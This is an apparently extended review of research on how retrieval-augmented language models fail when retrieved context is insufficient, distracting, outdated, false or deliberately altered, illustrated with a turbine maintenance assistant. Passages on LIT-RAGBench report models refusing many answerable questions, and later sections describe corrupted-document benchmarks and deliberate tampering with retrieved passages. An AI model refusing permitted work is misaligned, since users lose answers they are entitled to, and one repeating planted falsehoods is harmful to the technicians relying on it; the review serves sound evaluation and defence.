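| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
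| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

When Gemini 1.5 Pro did answer without sufficient context, four out of five answers were wrong. The errors in the left half of the table happened with the answer in the prompt, so better retrieval would not have prevented them.

Joren and colleagues' main finding is that models given insufficient context answer wrongly more often than they decline, but all five models in the table declined more often than they answered wrongly. The main finding comes from three larger benchmarks (FreshQA, HotpotQA and Musique), where the automatic rater supplied the labels and many questions require combining several facts. The stronger models also answered many more of those questions correctly without sufficient context, 35% to 62% by the paper's count. The balance between declining and guessing therefore depends heavily on the questions, and neither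 set of rates carries over to a turbine manual. In both sets of results, a sizeable share of insufficient contexts led to a wrong answer.

Retrieval also made the models less willing to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that fall occurred because the documents helped the models answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the study's authors, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. That comparison overstates the effect, since the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those for which retrieval had failed, which are probably harder.

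### Selective answering

Joren and colleagues consider it too heavy-handed to decline whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, because this safeguard also discards the correct answers that models give anyway. They found that these answers came from the model's memory, passages that filled one gap in that memory, correct guesses at what an ambiguous question meant, and yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

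Their alternative combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls cost too much, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression then turns the two signals into an estimated chance of error:

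$$\hat{P}(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1 s+b_2 c)}}$$

Here *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, *c* is the model's confidence, and the *b*s are weights fitted to questions with known answers. The system declines to answer when the estimate exceeds a threshold. With illustrative weights of 2, −2 and −3 and a confidence of 0.9, the estimate is 0.06 for sufficient context and 0.33 for insufficient context. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would answer in the first case and decline in the second, although the model was equally confident in both.

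Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Compared with using confidence alone, adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA at about 70% coverage, and by more than 10% for Gemma on the same questions at the strictest thresholds. The label made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where its weight in the regression was zero.

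Small gains in selective accuracy can remove many errors. If the turbine assistant answers 700 of 1,000 questions, raising the share it gets right from 90% to 95% cuts the wrong answers from 70 to 35 (illustrative figures). But the case against the simple rule is weaker for this assistant than for trivia. The assistant could only guess a waiting time from a private manual correctly by luck, so a developer loses little by having it decline. The implementation also has a weakness. To save cost, a smaller rater judged the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens and called the whole sufficient if any piece was, so a rule separated from its exception would still pass.

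Training a model to say "I don't know" worked badly. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 with insufficient context. On Musique, the model then declined 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before any fine-tuning, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Newer models and missing evidence

All of these models date from 2024. Measurements on later ones suggest that their behavior depends heavily on whether the prompt tells them what to do when information is missing. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only some of the parts. A technician might ask how long to wait, which tester to use and whether a second person must be present, and get passages on only two of the three. With no instruction about missing information,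 Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. The rates dropped to 0% and 6% when Mohammadi added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short.

The remaining errors were harder to see. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". A maintenance assistant could similarly drop the condition from "wait 15 minutes if the discharge circuit works". How often this happened is uncertain. The first judge model found added or strengthened claims in 2% and 8% of the covered parts under the instruction, and a stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. This was a pilot with 30 cases, and one person wrote the cases, the grading rules and the human labels.

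Mohammadi also tried a common faithfulness metric on 20 of the answers. It marked down every one, including five he had judged clean, because it counts statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A team that tunes its assistant on that metric would penalise correct refusals.

Models also refuse unanswerable questions much more reliably when the passages are off the subject. In the tests in *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a system refused 99% of questions on subjects outside its corpus, but only 66% of unanswerable questions on subjects that the corpus covered. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found the same pattern in four models on legal questions. It reports 95% correct refusals when the context was random text, and far more confusion when keyword or vector search had chosen the passages. Nearly every unanswerable question that a technician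 asks will be about turbines, so the 66% refusal rate is more relevant.

The retriever's scores don't reliably show that evidence is missing either. In *Signed but Steerable*, the vector similarity score ranked an answerable question above an on-topic unanswerable one 69% of the time on one dataset, where chance would be 50%. A model trained to detect missing answers reached 86% on that dataset but only 70% on a second, where another method did best. Developers have to calibrate any such check on their own system's documents.

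Two multiple-choice tests give less direct evidence about the newest models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models abstained an average of 5 percentage points more often when the right option was replaced with another wrong one. The increase was largest for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each, and was statistically significant only for those two. Astra also abstained on 63% of the questions when the right answer was listed, so a model that abstains often does not necessarily abstain at the right times. In a clinical test, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that with the right answer removed, GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" in 19% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 38%. A list of options encourages a model to pick one, so the rates may differ when models write free answers from documents, but neither result supports the idea that newer models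 solve the problem by default.

Refusing too often is also a problem. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of answerable questions, GPT-5 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. A technician who is refused an answer to one in four reasonable questions will soon stop asking. Small open models can do fairly well when told to output "No answer". In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Llama 3.1 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 83% accuracy when the prompt contained several passages. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that, for small models, an instruction to abstain stops working once a passage is false.

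### Why a similar passage does more damage than a random one

Put the K4 procedure in the prompt next to a page on painting the tower, and the model has little to confuse. The paint page contains no isolation steps and no waiting time before opening a cabinet. The K3 procedure contains both. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, worked out a way to measure the difference. They give a model the question *q* and a single irrelevant passage *p*, tell it to answer from the passage or else abstain, and read off the probability that it abstains:

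$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{abstain}\mid q,p)$$

As an illustration, if the model abstains with probability 0.98 when given the paint page and 0.10 when given the K3 procedure, the two passages have distracting effects of 0.02 and 0.90. Measuring this takes little compute because the model does not have to write an answer.

The researchers collected irrelevant passages for questions from four public datasets. Some came from ordinary vector search over Wikipedia, with or without a second model to re-sort the results. Others came from a search skewed away from the known answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in four styles: a related topic, a hypothetical case, a wrong answer that the passage denies, and a wrong answer marked as uncertain. A filter removed any passage that contained or implied the right answer.

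They then placed the passage that holds the answer in the prompt together with a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). The table gives each model's accuracy on Natural Questions with the answer passage alone, in percent, and the points it lost after the researchers added a distractor:

| Model | Accuracy, answer passage only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, hard distractor |
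|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered every model's score by at least 5.9 points even though the answer was in the prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model did little better than the 8-billion one. A model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also scores as "distracted", so Amiraz and colleagues recommend using the measure to rank passages for one question. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 compare passages across questions, so some of the gap between the last two columns may come from the questions themselves.

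Better search may not solve the problem of distracting passages. It finds the right passage more often, but the wrong passages it also returns resemble the right one more closely. The higher the retriever ranked an irrelevant passage, the more it distracted the model, and re-sorting the results made the top irrelevant passages more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage that misleads the retriever tends to mislead the model too.

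Denials and disclaimers gave less protection than one would expect. In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The distractor included the name of the wrong film, with a statement that this answer is a popular misconception. Falcon 3 3B still answered with the wrong film, even though the correct passage was in the same prompt. Safety manuals contain many similar sentences, such as "Never assume that 5 minutes is enough", which place the wrong number next to the subject of the question.

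The seven models were also vulnerable to largely the same passages. If that holds more widely, a second model that checks the first one's answers against the same context is not an independent safeguard, so an assurance case should not multiply their error rates.

Training on hard distractors helped, but it had a side effect. When no passage held the answer, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, and those correct answers can only have come from the model's memory. That is a gain in a quiz, but a maintenance assistant should decline to answer when no retrieved passage holds the answer.

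### Near-identical records

In technical and financial archives, the hard distractor is often last year's version of the right document. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) analyses a 780-page financial report in which the year and unit of a figure appear in a header some distance above it. Splitting the report into passages without breaking up its tables reduced the share of passages with no unit from 18.0% to 0.3%. However, 28.9% of the passages with numbers still had no fiscal year, so neither a person nor a model could tell from such a passage alone which year it describes.

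Seekr, an AI vendor, tested the effect on US Treasury financial statements, which differ little from year to year. As Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reported in November, the company put 80 questions to two open models under three conditions:

| Documents supplied | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
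| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all statements returned (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The middle row isolates distraction, because the right statement was always present. Out of 80 questions, Llama's correct answers fell from 76 to 68 and Qwen's from 74 to 70. Qwen's loss of four could easily be chance, even if no answer changed from wrong to right. Llama's loss of eight is harder to dismiss as chance, and it lies in the range that Amiraz and colleagues measured on quite different material. The bottom row leaves out questions that the models declined, so it is not strictly comparable with the others, but the drop is so large that wrong retrieval must account for most of it, as Seekr concluded. On this archive of near-copies, then, failing to retrieve the right statement reduced accuracy more than distraction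 did. The study comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject and covers two models from 2024.

More recent models also mix up sources. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* describes CiteVQA, a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files. A model scores only if its answer is right and it cites the exact paragraph, table or figure. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone and 59 when the citation also had to be right. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 76. Wrong citations weaken the technician's best defence, which is to check the turbine type and revision number on the cited page, although they don't prove that the model read the wrong passage.

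### Position and length

A passage's position in the prompt can determine whether the model uses it. In the best-known pattern, called "lost in the middle", models use material at the beginning or end of a long context more reliably than material in between. Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, identifies this as a main reason why small models omit the key fact when they summarise passages for the answering step. Kim trained the summariser with the useful documents scattered among useless ones so that it could not learn to favour one position. Amiraz and colleagues controlled for the effect by running every pair of passages in both orders and averaging the results. Their published accuracies therefore do not show any difference between the orders, although a deployed system uses only one.

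A longer context may add the missing evidence, but it also adds distractors and pushes the needed passage further from the ends. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens somewhat increased the number of contexts with enough information to answer the question, while raising it to 10,000 added almost none. Beyond 6,000 tokens, the extra text therefore brought mainly the two drawbacks.

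Shortening the context can stop a model from answering questions it would otherwise get right. In *Signed but Steerable*, keeping only the three best sentences made the system almost three times as fast, and 96% of the shortened contexts still contained the words of the answer, but correct answers fell from 75% to 44%. Wrong answers hardly changed. The model declined far more often, presumably because a sentence without its surroundings no longer showed what it was about.

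CiteVQA provides indirect evidence that these difficulties persist in current models. Its documents average about 40 pages, and the share of the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview located fell from about 69% to 55% when a question drew on several documents. But the benchmark varies length, number of documents and difficulty together, so the drop can't be attributed to the position of the evidence. A position curve from a 2023 model is equally poor evidence about a model in use today.

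A developer can run a simple experiment to measure how the position of the evidence and the length of the prompt affect a particular system. The developer chooses questions that revision 4 answers, builds prompts with ten passages, and moves the revision 4 passage from first place to tenth while keeping everything else the same. A second test keeps that passage in one place and lengthens the prompt, once with unrelated text and once with K3 procedures, to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 90%, the uncertainty at each position is about four percentage points either way, so detecting a five-point drop takes more questions. The developer should repeat the experiment after every change of model.

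### Can irrelevant text help?

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues, in *The Power of Noise*, and Wu and colleagues, in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, found that adding certain kinds of irrelevant text improved answers. Nobody disputes that similar passages do harm; the disagreement is about text unrelated to the question. *The Distracting Effect*, which shares two authors with *The Power of Noise*, summarizes the earlier result more modestly, reporting that distracting passages degrade answers but random ones do not.

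Later measurements give the stronger claim little support. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, adding random passages to the supporting one lowered scores by two to three points. In Amiraz and colleagues' table, even weak distractors lowered the accuracy of all seven models, by 0.5 to 5.4 points, though a weak distractor may still be closer to the question than random text. These results show that the benefit is not general, but neither experiment repeats the original set-ups, so the benefit may still exist for particular models and prompts.

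If the benefit is real, it may arise because models decline to answer less often when they have any context at all, as Joren and colleagues found. Extra text might turn some refusals into answers, a few of which would be right. The score on a benchmark that counts only correct answers would then rise, even if wrong answers became more common too. Anyone who wants to pad prompts because of these results should count refusals and wrong answers separately. Harmless padding would also be hard to find for the turbine assistant, because every document in its corpus is about turbines.

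## What models do when the documents are false, outdated or contradictory

If the retriever returns only the withdrawn revision 3 of the K4 manual, the model can avoid the outdated 5-minute wait only by remembering something different, and it remembers very little of a private manual. (All turbine figures in this section are illustrative.)

### Memory against context

When memory and context disagree, the model in effect picks one of them. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how six models pick, using 1,294 questions, each paired with a text that answers it. The questions covered drug dosages from a medical reference work, news reports, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each model answered from memory, and then with the text in the prompt, either intact or with the answer changed. The researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years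 by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones.

They tested true documents as well as false ones because a model that ignored every document would look perfectly robust if all the documents were false. The results, in percent:

| Model | Document false, memory right: followed the document | Document false, memory right: kept its answer | Document right, memory wrong: followed the document |
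|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus made equally good use of true documents, but Opus accepted only half as many false ones. A model can therefore resist some false documents without losing the benefit of true ones. (The paper also gives a set of error rates exactly half as large, apparently because it averages over both situations. The rates above match its abstract.)

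The readiness to follow documents is what makes retrieval worth having. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with the article. Over all subjects it scored 46.7% from memory and 94.1% with correct documents. With false documents it kept about a third of the answers it knew, which leaves roughly 0.467 × 0.327 = 15.3% correct. If a share *x* of the documents is correct, retrieval breaks even with memory when

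$$94.1x+15.3(1-x)=46.7$$

which gives *x* ≈ 0.40. On these questions, then, GPT-4o would gain from retrieval on average even if more than half of its documents were wrong. For a private manual, where memory contributes almost nothing, the break-even point is close to zero. Developers have good reason to build models that follow documents, and average accuracy will reward them for it while the models go on repeating whatever errors the documents contain.

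Models rejected some errors, and they adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. For example, the highest daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but kept 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency offers some protection against a slipped decimal point but none against revision 3, because 5 minutes is as plausible as 15.

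Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction, which compares the model's confidence with and without the document and keeps the answer that ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy over both situations rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected more correct documents. The correction depends on the model having useful knowledge of the subject, and for the K4 converter it would compare the manual with whatever the model has learned about converters in general.

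### Stubborn models and gullible ones

Earlier experiments seemed to contradict one another. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) found that models answered from memory about 47% of the time, while *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al.) found that they followed a false document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* both attribute the difference to the quality of the false text. Longpre and colleagues changed only one name in a passage, so the rest still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Revision 3 is closer to the passages Xie and colleagues used, since all of it was once correct.

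Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence presented as a new source that disagreed with their answer. Telling the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

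These rates are probably near the upper end. The false sentence appeared in the user's message with no indication of its source, so a model that repeated it may have accepted the user's premise. The count also includes obscure works that a model may not have known. But four of the five models followed the sentence at least 94% of the time even for the best-known third of the subjects. Models that had already committed to an answer did give up well-known facts less readily than obscure ones, and a waiting time from a company's private manual is very obscure.

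### Outdated guidance

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) come closest to the case of the withdrawn manual in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 real reversals of guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as a treatment that guidelines once recommended and later withdrew. For each reversal, they prepared a document with the old guidance and a matching one with the new. They counted harm only when a model answered correctly without any document and wrongly with the old one.

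With a neutral prompt, an outdated document overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. The samples were small (51 and 53 questions), but for each model the instruction turned 19 right answers into wrong ones and corrected none. The models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they were generally able to use retrieved text. GPT-5.5 could give the current answer to nearly all the medical questions, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers.

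In Mohammadi's pilot, one sentence telling the model to answer only from the supplied material removed nearly all unsupported claims, but a similar instruction here roughly doubled the damage from outdated documents. The developer of a maintenance assistant therefore faces a tradeoff, and testing the instruction only on current manuals will reveal only its benefit.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models use dates to recognise outdated guidance. For 50 reversals in guidance, they kept the old document unchanged and moved only the date of the question, from before the change to after it. The models should have switched answers but rarely did. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when this end date was in a sentence and in all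 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. The models chose between two given answers in this test, so they may do worse when they write their own.

An issue date on the cover of revision 3 is therefore weak protection. The manual cannot include its own withdrawal date, which nobody knew when it was printed, so someone has to add that date from a register of valid revisions. But a system that can look up the withdrawal can usually leave the passage out of the prompt, so adding the date matters mainly where old documents have to stay searchable, as in an accident investigation.

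*HoH* (2025) reports that when searches ignored dates, retrievers returned outdated documents more than half the time, and that these documents damaged answers far more than distracting passages did.

### Two answers in one prompt

If the retriever returns revisions 3 and 4 together, the prompt contains enough to reveal the conflict, but models mostly don't mention it. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting answers in texts of about 1,000 words, and nearly every reply gave only one. The prompt had asked for a name only, which discourages comment. Without that request, models reported more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority. A technician would see "5 minutes" or "15 minutes", with no hint that the other figure exists.

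False passages can also outweigh a true one. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, gave GPT-3.5 five documents per question and replaced the right answer with a wrong one in a growing share of them. Exact matches fell from 53.2% with no false documents to 45.0%, 37.8% and 24.2% with 15%, 25% and 35% false. The model scored 36.8% from memory alone, so at the highest level it would have done better without searching. The percentages probably understate how much of the relevant evidence was false, because only documents that contain the answer can be altered this way, and 35% of all documents may be most of those. Telling GPT-3.5 to pick out the altered documents before answering made little difference.

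### A benchmark of corrupted documents

Most of these experiments vary one kind of error at a time. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compare four kinds at three levels of severity, using the same search engine and questions throughout. The questions come from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article and used the language model Claude 3 Haiku to write twelve corrupted versions of each article. Including the clean versions, the corpus contains 182,546 documents.

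"Factual corruption" replaces the right answer with a wrong option in the same authoritative tone. "Contradiction" adds a statement that a different option is correct. "Numeric typo" drops, adds or swaps digits in the answer, and "relevance poisoning" adds off-topic filler. The writing model produced subtle, moderate and obvious versions of each type.

Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, which makes 52,500 evaluations. In one condition they had no documents. In another the search covered only clean documents, and in a third it covered the whole corpus. The remaining twelve each restricted the search to one type of corruption at one severity. The retriever supplied five passages, and the prompt gave no warning that documents might be wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three severities where a condition has them:

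| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents only | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Whole corpus | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
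| Relevance poisoning | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

The five models score within 1.4 points of one another when the documents are clean, so an evaluation using only clean documents would barely distinguish them. Under factual corruption, the gap between the best and worst models is 47.5 points. Qwen answered more questions correctly than Opus without documents, but scored 45 points lower than Opus with false ones.

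Yang and colleagues also found that moderate contradictions often did more damage than obvious ones. Sonnet scored 55.7% with subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek R1 also scored lowest with moderate contradictions, while Opus hardly varied. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of these gaps might be chance, but with 700 questions in each condition, even the smallest gap between moderate and obvious for the four models other than Opus (8.4 points) is more than three standard errors. However, nobody checked whether people would find the "moderate" documents less obvious than the "obvious" ones, so the lower scores may reflect how Claude 3 Haiku worded the documents.

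### What the corrupted documents contained

Because of how the documents were built, the table does not support the conclusion that uninformative documents or typing errors do little harm.

The body of the paper describes relevance poisoning as replacing the content with uninformative filler, but according to an appendix, the writing model added two or three off-topic sentences and kept the correct answer. Llama's scores fit the appendix. It answered 42.3% of the questions with no documents and about 96% with subtle or moderate filler, which would be impossible if the answer had been removed. This condition therefore tests whether a model can find an answer among off-topic sentences, and it usually can. The condition does not test how models respond to missing evidence, which led to many wrong answers in the experiments of Joren and colleagues.

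The numeric typo test has a similar flaw. It changes a figure inside the correct option but keeps the option's letter, and the benchmark scores only the letter, so a model could copy the wrong figure and still get full marks. One of the three typo patterns is a missing digit, which could turn a 15-minute wait into a 5-minute one. A technician works from the figure, so 89% to 96% accuracy on this test is not evidence that a model would handle typing errors in a manual safely.

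The clean scores are also inflated, because each clean article states the letter of the correct option and marks that option with an asterisk. Llama's rise from 42.3% to 98.6% shows that it copies a marked answer well, which takes less reading than finding an answer in a real manual.

Factual corruption is the most informative condition, but it represents a worst case. Each question had only one article of a given type and severity, so the other four passages concerned other questions and the search could not find a clean document. The same happens when nobody has uploaded revision 4. Accuracy under this condition therefore does not predict the failure rate of a corpus with occasional errors.

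Yang and colleagues measure harm as the drop from the clean score, and Llama's drop is the largest (71.4 points). However, much of that drop comes from questions Llama could not answer without documents. Qwen is the most vulnerable of the five models when the comparison is with scores without documents. False articles overturned at least 64% of the answers Qwen got right without documents, compared with at least 36% for Llama and at least 5% for Opus. These are lower limits because some answers may have changed from wrong to right.

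Three details make the size of Opus's lead uncertain. A Claude model wrote every corruption, and two of the tested models are also Claude models, although Sonnet's poor results suggest that being from the same family gives little protection by itself. It is also unclear from the paper whether the asterisk moved to the wrong option in the falsified articles. If it sometimes stayed on the right one, a model could detect the mismatch. The scoring software also takes the first letter from A to D in a reply as the answer. If it does not require the letter to stand alone, a reply that opens with "Based on" counts as B. That could explain why Opus 4.6 scored below the older Sonnet 4 without documents, and the comparison between Qwen and Opus depends on that score. The gap of 45 points under factual corruption is still too large to dismiss on these grounds.

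In the whole-corpus condition, corrupted versions outnumber clean ones twelve to one and make up about 79% of the retrieved passages. The passages are less misleading than that share suggests, because seven of the 13 versions of each article give only the right letter (the clean one, three with typos and three with filler), three give both the right letter and a wrong one, and three give only a wrong letter. Sonnet still scored 4.3 points lower than it did with no documents.

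The contradiction results deserve more attention than they get in the paper. Sonnet did no better with articles that contained both the right answer and a statement contradicting it than with articles from which the right answer had been removed. The contradicting statement comes at the end and reads like a correction, which may be why models accept it. Service bulletins and handwritten amendments also look like added corrections, and most are valid, so a maintenance assistant can't be told to ignore them.

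### Misleading posts and altered passages

Documents can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates were true or false, using Reddit discussions as the corpus. (Their benchmark, RAGuard, is unrelated to the retrieval method for wind maintenance of the same name.) Every model scored lower with retrieved posts than without them, although the prompts warned that the posts might be unrelated or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with one post and 68.6% with five. Some models' losses were small enough to be chance, such as o4-mini's drop from 63.7% to 62.8% with one post and 63.1% with five.

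When Zeng and colleagues supplied only misleading posts, every model scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing. This is partly because of how they selected the posts, since they labelled a post misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. The result from ordinary search is less affected by this problem, but it applies to a corpus of opinions and arguments with no authoritative source. A set of controlled manuals is very different, but the comparison becomes relevant as soon as someone adds technicians' field notes to it. A note such as "We usually open it after five minutes and have never had trouble" may be an honest report, but it is dangerous in a prompt about isolation.

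Someone with access to the system can also alter passages on purpose, between the search and the prompt. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, simulated this with simple automatic edits to the three passages that a small system had retrieved. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Among questions that it answered correctly from intact passages, the share it no longer answered correctly was:

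| Passages altered | No longer correct | Declined to answer (all runs) | Repeated an altered detail (all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 34.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 62.9% | 15.2% |

Fasolino calls the second column the "fooled rate", but it counts refusals as well as false answers. When all three passages were altered, the model mostly declined to answer. A refusal did not indicate that the model had detected the edits, because in more than half of the replies that repeated an altered detail, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

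The increase down the table is not purely an effect of the number of altered passages, because the rows contain different mixtures of questions. Many passages had nothing the software could change, and changing numbers in all three passages succeeded in only 6% of attempts. The model declined 31.3% of the time in the top row, against 12.2% in a separate run with intact passages, which suggests that the passages the software could not edit belonged to harder questions. The test also has only 37 distinct questions. An earlier version of the study had altered at least one passage even in its supposedly clean baseline, and Fasolino withdrew several conclusions as a result. Any team that plants errors in its own test corpus should log which ones reached the prompt.

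A control run tested missing evidence, which Yang and colleagues did not. When given three true passages on unrelated subjects and told to answer only from the context, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. When given no context and told to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% when answering from intact passages. The questions were about famous people and places, so the model could answer from memory far better than it would if asked about a private manual.

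The frequent refusals conflict with *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, in which an instruction to abstain stopped working for small models when a passage was false. The quality of the false text may again be the reason. Fasolino's edits came from a fixed list of substitutions and sometimes made a passage contradict itself, which gives a model a reason to decline. If a person rewrote the passages consistently, the model would no longer have that reason and would probably repeat more of the false details. Some defences mathematically guarantee a limit on the damage that a given number of false passages can do, but only under stated assumptions.

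## Measuring how reliability falls as context gets worse

Error rates in published experiments vary so much with the documents, questions and models that a developer cannot use them to predict the error rate of a system that answers questions from a turbine manual. The developer can measure that rate with a degradation test, which involves keeping the questions fixed, making one property of the context worse by known amounts, and recording how the answers change. Standards for safety-critical software already call for tests with abnormal inputs, and a degradation test is the equivalent for retrieved text.

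### Changing one thing at a time

For the turbine assistant, the developer might take 300 questions answered in revision 4 of the K4 manual and build prompts with five passages each. One is the right passage from revision 4, and the other four start out as unrelated text. The developer then replaces the unrelated passages one at a time with K3 procedures of the same length, running all 300 questions with zero to four K3 procedures in the prompt. The prompt length, the position of the right passage, the instructions and the model stay the same, so any clear change in the answers comes from the K3 procedures. In separate runs, the developer can cut the right passage short, remove it, or replace it with the revision 3 version.

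A test that adds documents without the answer can accidentally also reduce the number that contain it. This happened in an early benchmark, the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) built from news articles and described in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave each model five documents per question and raised the share that were on the subject but lacked the answer. As this share rose from 0 to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, ChatGPT's accuracy on the 300 English questions fell from 96.33% to 94.67%, 94.00%, 90.00% and 76.00%. Because the total stayed at five, the number of documents containing the answer fell from five to one. The drop in accuracy may come from the added noise or from the answer appearing in fewer documents.

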